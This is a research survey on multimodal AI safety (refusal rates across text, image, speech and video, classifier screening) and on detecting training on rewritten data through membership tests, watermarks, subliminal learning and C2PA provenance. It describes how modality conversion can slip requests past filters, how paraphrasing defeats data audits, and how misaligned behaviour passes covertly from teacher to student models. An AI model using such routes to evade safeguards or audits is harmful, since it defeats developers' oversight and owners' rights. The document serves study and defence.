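Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns the harmful material. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, mentions classifiers that reduce harmful or sensitive content in its training data. A filter that reads only text would remove an article on making a toxin but keep a video of someone explaining the same steps. If the developer transcribes the video after filtering, the instructions enter the training data as text. Captions can also mislead the filter, because "laboratory apparatus" reveals little about what a diagram teaches. (Even reading everything may not be enough, since innocuous-looking synthetic data can pass on traits of the model that wrote it.)

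Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. If all the training examples are typed, the model may learn to react to particular words. A vision-language model turns a picture into numbers for its language component to process, and the numbers for a photo of a weapon may not trigger the refusal that the word would. Models also tend to rely disproportionately on text, as *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) found when it gave ten models text, images and sound that sometimes conflicted. The benchmark didn't test safety, but a model that gives little weight to a recording could easily miss a danger in it.

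A separate classifier screens what users send or what the model answers. One built for text can't process images or sound, so developers need to convert the input to text or build another classifier. ShieldGemma 2, a four-billion-parameter model, screens images. According to the *ShieldGemma model card*, Google's internal test set has about 500 synthetic examples for each type of harm. The results may therefore not hold for ordinary photos. A classifier that sees only the image can also miss danger that arises only when the image is combined with the user's question.

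### The same requests in four modalities

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *MUSE*. They took 200 harmful requests, covering 15 categories of harm, from two public benchmarks and sent each one as text, a picture of the text, synthetic speech and video. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers. The table shows how often each model refused, either explicitly or by avoiding the request.

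| Model | Text | Image | Speech | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not supported | not supported |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not supported | not supported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

For the four models that accept every modality, the average refusal rate was 95 percent for text, about 96 percent for images and speech, and 92 percent for video. With 200 requests, any one figure could vary by about three points by chance, so most of these differences mean little.

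GPT-4o refused only 71 percent of image requests, but Wang and colleagues classified none of its valid answers to them as full compliance. The refusal rate is also lower because they don't count empty or unusable answers as refusals. A lower refusal rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model helps more often. For typed requests, where they report both refusal and full compliance, the six models fully complied with 3.1 percent on average.

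These results show that turning a plainly harmful sentence into a picture or recording alone no longer does much to get it past a current model. They don't show how models handle danger that only an image or sound can convey, because every version of a request contained the same words.

A model can also look safe simply because it can't make out a harmful request in a recording. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which presents the same requests in one, two or three modalities, therefore scores safety only when the model has understood the input. Without this correction, a model might seem less safe after its speech recognition improved.

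*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing visual meaning. In conversations of several turns, it puts the signs of danger either in an image or in a written description. The stronger models it compared, including Claude Opus 4.5, were more cautious when they were given the image. So images don't always weaken safety, and a written description may leave out details that would have made the model more cautious.

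*OutSafe-Bench* (2025), by contrast, reports the highest risk scores on video for most of the models it tested. This result is harder to interpret, because a comparison between modalities is fair only if the test items are equally difficult. A model might do worse on video because the videos contain subtler material.

### Scores in developers' system cards

Developers' own reports cover newer models but rarely allow a direct comparison between modalities. OpenAI's GPT-Live card, from July 2026, compares the GPT-Live-1 voice model with the model behind the company's earlier Advanced Voice Mode. One test uses recordings that users agreed to share, and the other uses synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. Higher scores indicate safer behavior.

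| Subject | Real recordings, earlier model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, earlier model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
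| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The improvement on illicit behaviour was large in both tests. The fall in emotional reliance was not statistically significant on real recordings. GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, improved by similar amounts on synthetic speech.

However, OpenAI built the test of real recordings from cases that its earlier models had handled badly. Almost any new model would do better on its predecessor's mistakes, so the table probably exaggerates the progress. According to the card, the real recordings were also transcribed before answers were generated, so it is unclear whether the model heard the voices. The results suggest that speech has become safer, but without matching scores for typed requests, they don't show whether it is still less safe than text, or by how much.

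Google reports results for text and images separately, but only as changes from the previous version. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the result for text differs from the previous model's by 0.10 percentage points and the result for images by 0.33 points. Both versions could therefore have a large gap between text and images, or none. Publishing the underlying rates for a matched set of requests would show how large the gap is, and would take little extra work for a company that already runs both tests.

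### Can text-only safety training protect images?

In 2024 there was already evidence that it could. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, on harmful and ordinary text. They called the method unlearning, but it was aimed at behaviour, not at particular facts. It minimised

−0.5 × H + R + D

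where H is the model's loss on harmful answers, R is its loss on refusals such as "I cannot assist with this", and D measures how far its answers to ordinary questions drift from the original model's. The minus sign pushes the model away from harmful answers, while the other terms push it towards refusing and keep it useful. Only the language component changed. The part that processes images stayed as it was.

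The table shows how often the Llama Guard classifier labeled LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe. The image tests are two sets of requests designed to get past safety training.

| Training | Typed requests | Image test A | Image test B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | none |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on images with text | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
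| Refusal training on a more varied set of images with text | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

According to the paper's summary, text-only training cut the success rate of attacks to below 8 percent, and the detailed results support this for both models. Training on images took more than six times as long.

But the results don't show that text is better training material than images, because the image set used for unlearning was small and consisted entirely of pictures of text. When Chakraborty and colleagues used a more varied image set, the result on test A was almost as good as with text alone, even though they used ordinary refusal training. They acknowledge that the range of harms in the training data matters more than its modality.

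The training may also have made the models worse at answering text questions. LLaVA-1.5 remained as accurate on ordinary questions about pictures, but an automated rating of its answers to text questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31. LLaVA-1.6's rating fell much less, from 1.25 to 1.20. Neither test was designed to check whether the models had begun refusing innocent questions about alarming pictures, such as a pharmacist's question about a photo of pills.

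Later evidence suggests that the transfer is incomplete. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that models reliably refuse explicitly harmful text but fail on risky combinations of text and images. It compared pairs of requests that had the same unsafe image and the same underlying aim, one openly harmful and the other innocently worded.

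In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions produced internal states that were close on a measure of meaning but far apart on a measure of the tendency to refuse. The models may therefore have encoded what the user wanted without this triggering a refusal, but a single measure of meaning can't prove that they encoded the meaning of both versions equally well.

This fits the results from *MUSE*, in which models refused harmful words in whatever form they arrived. It fits the 2024 results less well, because text-only training still helped there even though some test requests depended on an object in a picture. Safety training on text can evidently transfer to visual danger, but developers can't assume that it has just because a model refuses pictures of harmful sentences.

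### Why might refusal transfer when forgetting doesn't?

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that text-only training works because every input eventually passes through the language model. This can't be the whole explanation, because facts pass through it too, yet models in the UNLINK-VL experiments that unlearned facts from text could still answer most questions about them from a photo.

The form of the answer does not explain the difference either. Refusal training, one of the methods tested in UNLINK-VL, also transferred poorly from text to images.

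A better explanation is that safety training teaches one broad habit, while factual unlearning has to make many narrow changes. Thousands of examples about weapons, drugs and fraud all teach a model to refuse when something seems harmful. The same habit can apply when the model detects harm in a picture. No similar general category includes Taylor Swift's birthplace but excludes those of other singers.

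The tests also treat overreach differently. Researchers count it as success when a model refuses a whole class of dangerous requests, including some it never saw in training, but as damage when a model forgets every singer's birthplace. Safety training can therefore be much less precise and still score well.

This explanation is a guess, because the two sets of experiments used different models, data and measures. Researchers could test it by training one model to refuse a broad category of harmless questions, such as anything about birthplaces, and another to refuse only questions about a few people's birthplaces. If breadth matters, the first model's refusals should carry over better to photos.

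### Converting an input before screening it

A developer that already has a good text classifier can transcribe speech, extract the words in an image or caption a picture, and then run the classifier on the resulting text. This uses conversion to enforce a restriction, and the developer doesn't need to collect new harmful images or recordings. It should work well for a harmful sentence read aloud, because the transcript keeps almost everything that matters.

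A filter that transcribes speech and then classifies the text can make errors at both steps. Suppose the transcription loses the crucial words in 5 percent of harmful recordings, and the classifier misses 5 percent of the rest. Together they miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent, of harmful recordings. If the system also wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless recordings, and one recording in 10,000 is harmful, it will flag about 110 harmless recordings for every harmful one it catches. The developer can reduce these false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful recordings.

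Captions are less reliable than transcripts because a picture has no single correct description. The caption "a bottle on a table" may be accurate but omit the warning label. A captioning model would have to identify which details are dangerous, which is much of what the safety classifier was meant to do.

Some risks in speech also come from the voice itself rather than the words. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists identifying speakers and generating voices without authorisation among the risks of the model's audio features. A speaker's age can also be lost in text, since a transcript of a twelve-year-old asking for advice may look the same as an adult's. For GPT-Live, OpenAI had testers examine how the models respond to childlike voices.

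Converting every input takes time and computing power, which matters most in a live conversation. It also creates another copy of what the user said. A company that keeps these transcripts to check its filters has to find and delete them when a user asks. Amazon allegedly failed to do this with Alexa transcripts.

### Screening meaning directly, or screening the answer

A developer can train one classifier to handle several modalities instead of converting everything to text. *OmniGuard* (2025) does this for text, images, video and audio, using the three- and seven-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. The classifier generates reasoning about an input before classifying it. The tests include combined inputs, such as an image with a question, and examine whether safety training on some modalities carries over to others left out of that training. If it does, developers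 would need fewer examples of harmful audio and video, which are harder to collect than text.

The internal states measured in Qwen3-VL and Gemma suggest that a developer could also train a model so that a dangerous picture moves it towards refusal even when the accompanying words are harmless. But too many dangerous pictures in the training set might teach the model to refuse any picture containing a knife, including one from a cookery lesson. Outsiders can't check a closed model's internal states, so they would have to judge the defence from the model's answers.

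Screening the answer almost entirely avoids the problem of input modality, since dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whether the user typed, spoke or photographed the question. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a related change in training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of only deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI reports that this improved safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework.

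Some answers are dangerous only in context. "Yes, those are safe to eat" is harmless in reply to a photo of apples but could be fatal in reply to a photo of wild mushrooms. A screen that checks the answer without the photo can't distinguish these cases. Models that answer in images or speech also need an output screen for those modalities.

In live speech, the user may hear part of an answer before a filter catches it. GPT-Live checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, and can redirect the answer, interrupt it or end the call. When the voice model passes a complex question to one of OpenAI's other models, that model's safety training applies to its work. This combination is probably safer than any one filter, but each added filter can also interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong.

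### What fixed requests leave out

The requests in *MUSE* are unusually easy to recognise as harmful. They also come from public benchmarks released in 2023 and 2024, so developers may have trained their models on the same or similar requests. A model that refuses 95 percent of these requests won't necessarily refuse 95 percent of the harmful requests it receives from real users.

OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 on both synthetic speech and recordings of real conversations. The synthetic speech covered clear, deliberately constructed risks, while the real recordings more often included unclear intentions, long histories and users who kept pushing. The model scored 0.91 for emotional reliance on synthetic speech but 0.82 on real recordings. This gap shows why a developer shouldn't rely on the synthetic test alone, though it doesn't directly measure how much safety falls in real use, because the two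 sets contain different cases.

A model that refuses everything can score well on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. *MTMCS-Bench* partly avoids this problem by pairing harmful questions with safe versions and also scoring helpfulness. For images and speech, a useful test would include harmless material that resembles harmful material, such as medical photos, news footage and actors rehearsing a threatening scene.

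Even a well-balanced benchmark can't show how common a problem is, because its designers choose how many examples of each kind to include. In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes tests of difficult conversations, which are close to a worst case, from measurements of live use. The latter can estimate how often risks arise and detect changes in what users do. Developers could report those measurements separately for typed, spoken and image-based conversations, but outside researchers can't because they don't have the conversations.

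## Experiments on detecting training on rewritten or synthetic data

A developer that trains a model only on rewrites of someone's work can deny having used the originals, and the owner usually can't inspect the training data. But the owner can still query the model and look for signs of the work in its behaviour. In experiments, a thorough rewrite made the standard tests for this almost useless. A newer method that imitates the rewrite recovered part of the lost accuracy, but not enough to prove that a developer used any particular text.

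Owners can also hide marks in their work before publishing it, though paraphrasing removes the least intrusive ones. The model that rewrites the work can leave its own traces, including preferences that a model trained on the rewritten text can pick up even though the text never mentions them.

### How a loss test works

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on a passage is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if p is always 0.5, and about 3 if p is always 0.05. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the simplest kind of membership inference treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the developer trained on the passage.

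A low loss on a text doesn't prove that a model was trained on it, because a model can easily predict a passage full of stock phrases even if it never trained on that passage. The owner needs to compare it with the loss on similar texts that the developer can't have used, such as unpublished drafts. Researchers often score a test by its "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5.

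Suitable comparison texts are hard to find. A newspaper could use articles it published after the model came out, but those describe new events, which could by themselves raise the model's loss. Partly for this reason, *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) says that membership inference has limited and contested reliability as evidence.

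### What rewriting does to the test

In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite Wikipedia texts in a lyrical style with vivid imagery. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-2 on the originals or the rewrites, then ran membership tests with the originals. The loss test scored a perfect 1.000 on the model trained on originals, but only 0.539 on the model trained on rewrites. Scores on four other tests fell to between 0.521 and 0.603. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of unused texts, the loss test caught only 4 percent of the texts behind the rewrites.

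The perfect score is largely due to the set-up. Each model made 30 training passes over about 100 texts, so it memorised them unusually well. Developers typically make far fewer passes over most of their training text, so a real owner would probably have a weaker signal even if the text had not been rewritten.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to test the model with texts that resemble the rewrites. The owner doesn't know how the developer rewrote her work, so she has to work it out from the model:

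1. She starts with a list of 23 styles, such as lyrics, recipes and interviews. A helper model rewrites the opening sentences of some of her texts in each style.
2. She gives these openings to the suspect model and measures how confidently it continues them. A model trained on lyrical rewrites should be more confident after a lyrical opening. She keeps the five styles with the highest confidence.
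3. The helper model rewrites all her texts and the comparison texts in each of the five styles. She runs the membership test on them and picks the style that best separates the two groups.
4. The suspect model continues some of the rewritten openings. The helper model looks for features of the continuations that its own rewrites lack, such as denser imagery, and adds them to the rewriting instructions. She keeps a change only if it separates the groups better, and repeats this step several times.
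5. She runs the membership test on the final rewrites.

Li and colleagues don't give a restored score for the lyrical Llama-2 model, but across ten other rewriting instructions, the remedy raised the loss test's average score on Llama-2 from 0.645 to 0.736. They give more detail for Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, and the table shows the average score of five tests on it.

| How the developer rewrote the text | Testing with originals | Testing with imitated rewrites |
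|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.793 | 0.904 |
| Conversational speech | 0.702 | 0.894 |
| Classroom lecture transcript | 0.667 | 0.764 |
| Smoother transitions only | 0.570 | 0.646 |
| Lyrics | 0.540 | 0.692 |
| Academic article | 0.525 | 0.546 |

Even a request for smoother transitions, with no new information, lowered the score to 0.570, so a simple rewrite can defeat the ordinary tests. The remedy can help even when it identifies the wrong style. It classified the news reports as lists of frequently asked questions and still improved the score. It barely helped with the academic articles, for which the developer's instructions allowed invented citations.

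### How strong is this evidence?

An owner who accuses a developer needs a test that rarely gives false alarms. When Li and colleagues allowed a false alarm rate of only 1 percent, the loss test with the remedy detected 11.2 percent of the training texts in the 23 listed styles, up from 4.7 percent without it. For other styles it detected 6.9 percent, up from none. A novelist with one short story would therefore probably learn nothing from the test, but a newspaper with thousands of articles could combine many weak signals into a stronger case.

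The remedy searches for whatever makes the owner's texts stand out, so it might find a pattern even in a model that was never trained on them. Li and colleagues checked this with a Pythia model trained on neither the texts nor any rewrites of them. The scores after the search were between 0.44 and 0.50, so the search did not create false evidence in this test. The check covered only one model and two collections of text, and a court would want many more before relying on it.

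A positive result also doesn't show who rewrote the text. If a fan posted a paraphrase of a story and a developer collected it from the web, the test could give the same result as if the developer had paraphrased the story to hide its use.

The longest version of the search took about 13 hours and cost about $39 in GPT-4o fees. Access may be a bigger obstacle than time or cost, because a loss test needs the model's probabilities for the tokens of the owner's text, and many commercial services don't provide them.

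### Watermarks that pass into a trained model

An AI company can watermark its model's outputs to find out whether rivals train on them. The watermark uses a secret key to slightly change how the model picks words, leaving a pattern that someone with the key can recognise.

Sander and Fernandez (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call watermarked text "radioactive" because they found that a model trained on it picks up traces of the watermark. With an open model, they could detect these traces when only 5 percent of its training text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

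The trace that watermarked training data leaves in a model may not last. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models can learn to write watermarked text themselves but lose this ability after further fine-tuning on normal text. A developer could therefore remove the trace without knowing it was there.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a newer watermark from Meta. For every candidate token v, the system uses the key and the three preceding tokens to calculate a number R between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the model gives the token a probability of p, the system picks the token with the highest value of

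R^(1/p)

Suppose "big" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "large" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. Raising each R to the power of 1/probability gives about 0.32 for "big" and 0.41 for "large", so the system writes "large". Over many different keys, it would still pick "big" 60 percent of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour any word overall. TextSeal alternates between two keys so that the same question doesn't always get the same answer. To check a text, the detector recalculates R for each token and tests whether the R values are higher than chance would explain.

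Sander and colleagues tested whether the watermark survives distillation. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote watermarked solutions to maths problems, and they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,352 solutions that passed their quality checks. They then recorded which token the smaller model predicted as most likely at each point in the same solutions. The predictions favoured tokens with a high R so strongly that the probability of this happening by chance was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Two other watermarks also passed to the smaller model, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini.

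This is extremely strong evidence, but Sander and colleagues had advantages that a company investigating a rival might lack. They knew which solutions the smaller model had trained on and could see its predictions at every point. They also trained it on the solutions as written. If a rival first had another model rewrite them, the new tokens would no longer follow the key, so most of the trace would probably disappear. The test also detects copying from an AI model, so it is of little use to an author whose writing carries no watermark.

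### Marks that authors can add themselves

Li, Eichler and colleagues designed a mark made of characters that take up no space on the screen, arranged as a "cue" and a matching "reply". An author inserts both repeatedly between the words of her documents. A model fine-tuned on the documents may learn that the reply follows the cue, so she can later give it text with only the cue and check whether it produces the reply.

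To rule out coincidence, the author does the same with other marks that she received but never published. Suppose a trusted organisation gives her 100 marks and she picks one at random to publish. If the developer never used her documents, the published mark has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all the others. This is much more practical than a loss test because she doesn't need comparison texts or token probabilities.

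In experiments with two open models and three collections of text, the test detected 29 of 30 marks. Unpublished marks never produced a reply in more than 100,000 attempts. In most of these experiments, 40 of the 1,000 training documents carried the mark. The method is for fine-tuning, and Li, Eichler and colleagues don't claim it works for the far larger collections used in pretraining.

All of the marks survived random typos and conversion to lower case, and 99.9 percent survived when a program replaced about half the words with synonyms. But none survived when a model paraphrased the text, or when software translated it into French or Russian and back. A developer who knows about the marks can also delete the invisible characters.

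Whether the marks survive also depends on the file format. Four websites, including Wikipedia and Reddit, preserved the information in all 130 characters that the researchers tried, but a PDF preserved 20 at most. The marks would also be lost if someone read the text aloud or photographed it, because the characters are silent and invisible. Losing the marks can keep the author from detecting training, but it doesn't increase the risk of a false accusation.

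A watermark is more likely to survive conversion if it is part of the text's meaning. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. If a model can later supply the invented details, it must have learned them from the marked text or a copy. A faithful translation or transcript would normally keep an invented name or date, though a short summary could easily drop it. Readers may also believe the invention, a risk that a novelist might accept but a medical journal couldn't.

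### Testing a model trained on transcripts

All of these tests of membership and marks use text for both training and testing. A lecturer who suspects that a developer trained on a transcript of her recorded lecture can transcribe the recording herself and run a loss test on her transcript. Two accurate transcripts of the same speech should be nearly identical, so this conversion should weaken the test much less than a lyrical rewrite would. If the developer trained on a summary of the lecture, she would also have to write a similar summary.

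If the model accepts audio, the lecturer could play it the recording instead, but that would probably work less well. Wen and colleagues' experiments with invented people showed that what a model learns from descriptions carries over only partly to pictures. Researchers could test this for speech by training a model on transcripts of some lectures, then comparing its responses to recordings of those lectures and of others. An invented fact would also suit a lecturer better than invisible characters, since she could say it aloud.

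### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data can carry information about the model that wrote it even when the content seems irrelevant. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that mentioned the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before (experiment summarised in Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*).

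The researchers got a similar result with a teacher fine-tuned to behave badly in a broad range of situations. The student picked up the bad behaviour from numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases, which are closer to what a data launderer would produce. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose the favored animal more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. The effect was small for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

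The preference transferred to the student even when the sentences contradicted it. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. So a rewrite can preserve the meaning of every sentence and still pass on a preference that was not in the original.

### Do the two models have to be related?

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. Their explanation is that if the two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

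Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models it tested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a trait can transfer between different models when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects, where the answers may contain subtle hints about the trait.

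*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer through numbers between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, but it was much less common and usually weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. With the same model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the control group, and the typical increase among them was 35 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14 percent of students did, and the typical increase was 2.5 points.

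Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. They found it when they trained a small set of added weights with LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. In one case, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the training instructions, but only 12.9 percent without them.

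Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained a whole model, so "artifact" seems too strong, though their model had only 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues' warning about instructions still matters, because a safety test whose instructions differ from those used in training could miss a trait that users later encounter.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues say in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that no earlier work had studied whether subliminal learning crosses from one modality to another. They trained a vision-language model on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved cats, then used it to interpret prompts for an image generator. Given the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often than it did with the original vision-language model. A teacher's favourite colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures.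 Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more cats, so students mainly picked up the subject and not the teacher's opinion of it.

### What this means for content filters

A filter that checks a dataset for harmful content can't detect a preference in a list of numbers or a faithful paraphrase. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated it. Testing the model is easy for a company that uses its own, but a developer who downloads a dataset may not know which model generated it, since dataset records often omit the source.

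Developers can also look for subliminal learning directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in all eight new tasks it tried and presents a method that detects and prevents it without making the student worse at the task. Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student from the changes in its weights, even when the trait didn't show up in pictures. Both approaches are promising, but most of the traits tested were simple, such as a favourite animal, and a tendency to deceive users might be harder to recognise.

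Subliminal learning is little help to copyright owners. An inherited preference is weak evidence of a model's origin, because GPT-4.1 nano already chose dolphins about 32 percent of the time before any fine-tuning. The experiments also don't suggest that one model could pass a novel's plot to another through a list of numbers.

### Consent and privacy

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data can let developers get around the need for consent when the original data is personal. Suppose a company has photos of people who never agreed to facial recognition. It could train an image generator on the photos, use it to create faces of people who don't exist, and train the recognition system only on those faces.

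Whitney and Norman point out that the FTC's power to make companies delete models has depended on showing that people hadn't consented to the use of their data. Synthetic faces make this harder, because none of them belongs to a person who could complain. An order worded as broadly as Everalbum's might still reach a system trained on synthetic faces. (Mukherjee and Chang's presumption of taint would do something similar in copyright.) But the regulator would first have to find out which photos the generator had trained on.

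Synthetic data can also protect the same people. A hospital could give researchers invented patient records with realistic patterns of illness instead of real medical histories. A company could test facial recognition without collecting thousands more faces. Whitney and Norman's objection is much weaker if the original data came from people who agreed to this use, or if a program created the faces by rules without copying anyone's photo.

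Synthetic data also doesn't automatically protect privacy. A generator that has memorised a patient's record might reproduce it, and this risk is usually greater when the synthetic data follows the original more closely. The hospital can look for close copies before it releases the data, and use membership inference to check whether the generator reveals who was in the original records.

Passing those checks wouldn't answer Whitney and Norman's objection, because consent and privacy protect different interests. A synthetic face may reveal nobody's identity even though its generator was trained on photos that people gave for another purpose. To respect both interests, a company needs permission to use the generator's training data and evidence that the generator's outputs don't expose anyone.

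## Tests of watermarks and provenance records through conversion

People can mark their work so that anyone who finds a copy can check where it came from. Whether a mark survives conversion depends on what carries it. A transcript keeps none of a recording's metadata or sound, so a mark in either is lost, but a mark in the choice of words can survive. In one 2026 experiment, a detector that transcribed speech clips found such a mark in about 90 percent of them, though a paraphrase would probably have removed it. A record in an outside database survives any conversion, but someone who has only the transcript needs a way to find the record.

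### Content credentials

The best-known provenance records are content credentials. Their specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA (2026), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A credential is a list of statements about a file, such as which camera or AI model made it and how someone edited it. The software that writes the list signs it with a secret key, and C2PA calls the result a manifest.

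The manifest contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. If anyone changes those bytes, the hash no longer matches. This makes tampering easy to spot, but it also ties the manifest to one exact version of the file, so even a compressed copy of the same video needs a new manifest.

The new manifest can list the original file as an "ingredient" and include a copy of the original's manifest. Suppose a university publishes a lecture video with a credential, and someone transcribes it with software that supports the standard. The software could sign a manifest for the transcript that names the video and includes the video's whole record, including any opt-out. A developer who downloaded the transcript could then trace it to the lecture.

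Of all these schemes, ingredients come closest to following data through a conversion, but they depend on the person who does the converting to record the source. Someone who wants to hide it will save a text file without recording an ingredient. A later editor can also blank out parts of an ingredient's record, though the new manifest has to list what is missing. A validator (a program that checks credentials) can confirm the signature on the ingredient's record, but it can't compare that record with the original file. A valid manifest therefore shows that somebody said the transcript came from the lecture, but readers still have to trust that the words match.

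Plain text has no metadata fields, so version 2.3 of the C2PA specification lets software embed the manifest in the text as invisible characters. These characters survive copying and pasting, according to the documentation for the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. But if someone copies only a few paragraphs, the hash no longer matches and a validator should reject the manifest. The characters are also as easy to delete as the invisible marks that authors can add to their documents.

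### Do the records survive on platforms?

Files often lose their credentials even when their modality doesn't change. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" among the causes.

In 2025, the online publication Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them, as all five had promised. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the 516 posts, about a third. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

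A missing label doesn't necessarily mean the platform deleted the record. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, traced many of the March failures to mismatched formats. Meta AI used an older type of metadata that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. Pinterest read the C2PA records from OpenAI's tools but not the more complex ones from Google's. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so those records almost certainly survived at least until the platforms checked them.

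The two audits measured whether AI companies write the records and whether platforms read and display them. The published results don't show whether a scraper that downloads a video from the platform still gets its record, which matters more for training data.

People can also deliberately remove a record before they post a file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter this, a checker would have to treat every file without a record as suspicious. That would not work for text today, since almost none of it has a record.

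### Recovering a lost record

If a file has lost its manifest, software may be able to use a watermark or a fingerprint to find a stored copy of the manifest. A watermark can hide an identification number in the pixels or sound. Software calculates a fingerprint from the content itself, as in the proposed EU opt-out registry, without adding anything to the file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* calls manifests backed up in this way "Durable Content Credentials".

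According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a watermark holds much less information than a manifest but may survive a screenshot that removes the manifest. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend linking the two. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for confident automatic results and expensive to use at scale, but helpful to an investigator who checks matches by hand. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and so has an interest in its success, but the report openly discusses weaknesses, including attacks that make a real photo look AI-generated.

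Neither method helps with a transcript. A transcript has no sound from which to read the number, and a fingerprint will match only if the database also holds the text.

### Weaknesses in the signatures

Even a provenance record that survives conversion may be unreliable. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that attackers could replace the timestamp on a C2PA signature without detection. Attackers could also change the location recorded in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, because the phone's hash did not cover that part of the file.

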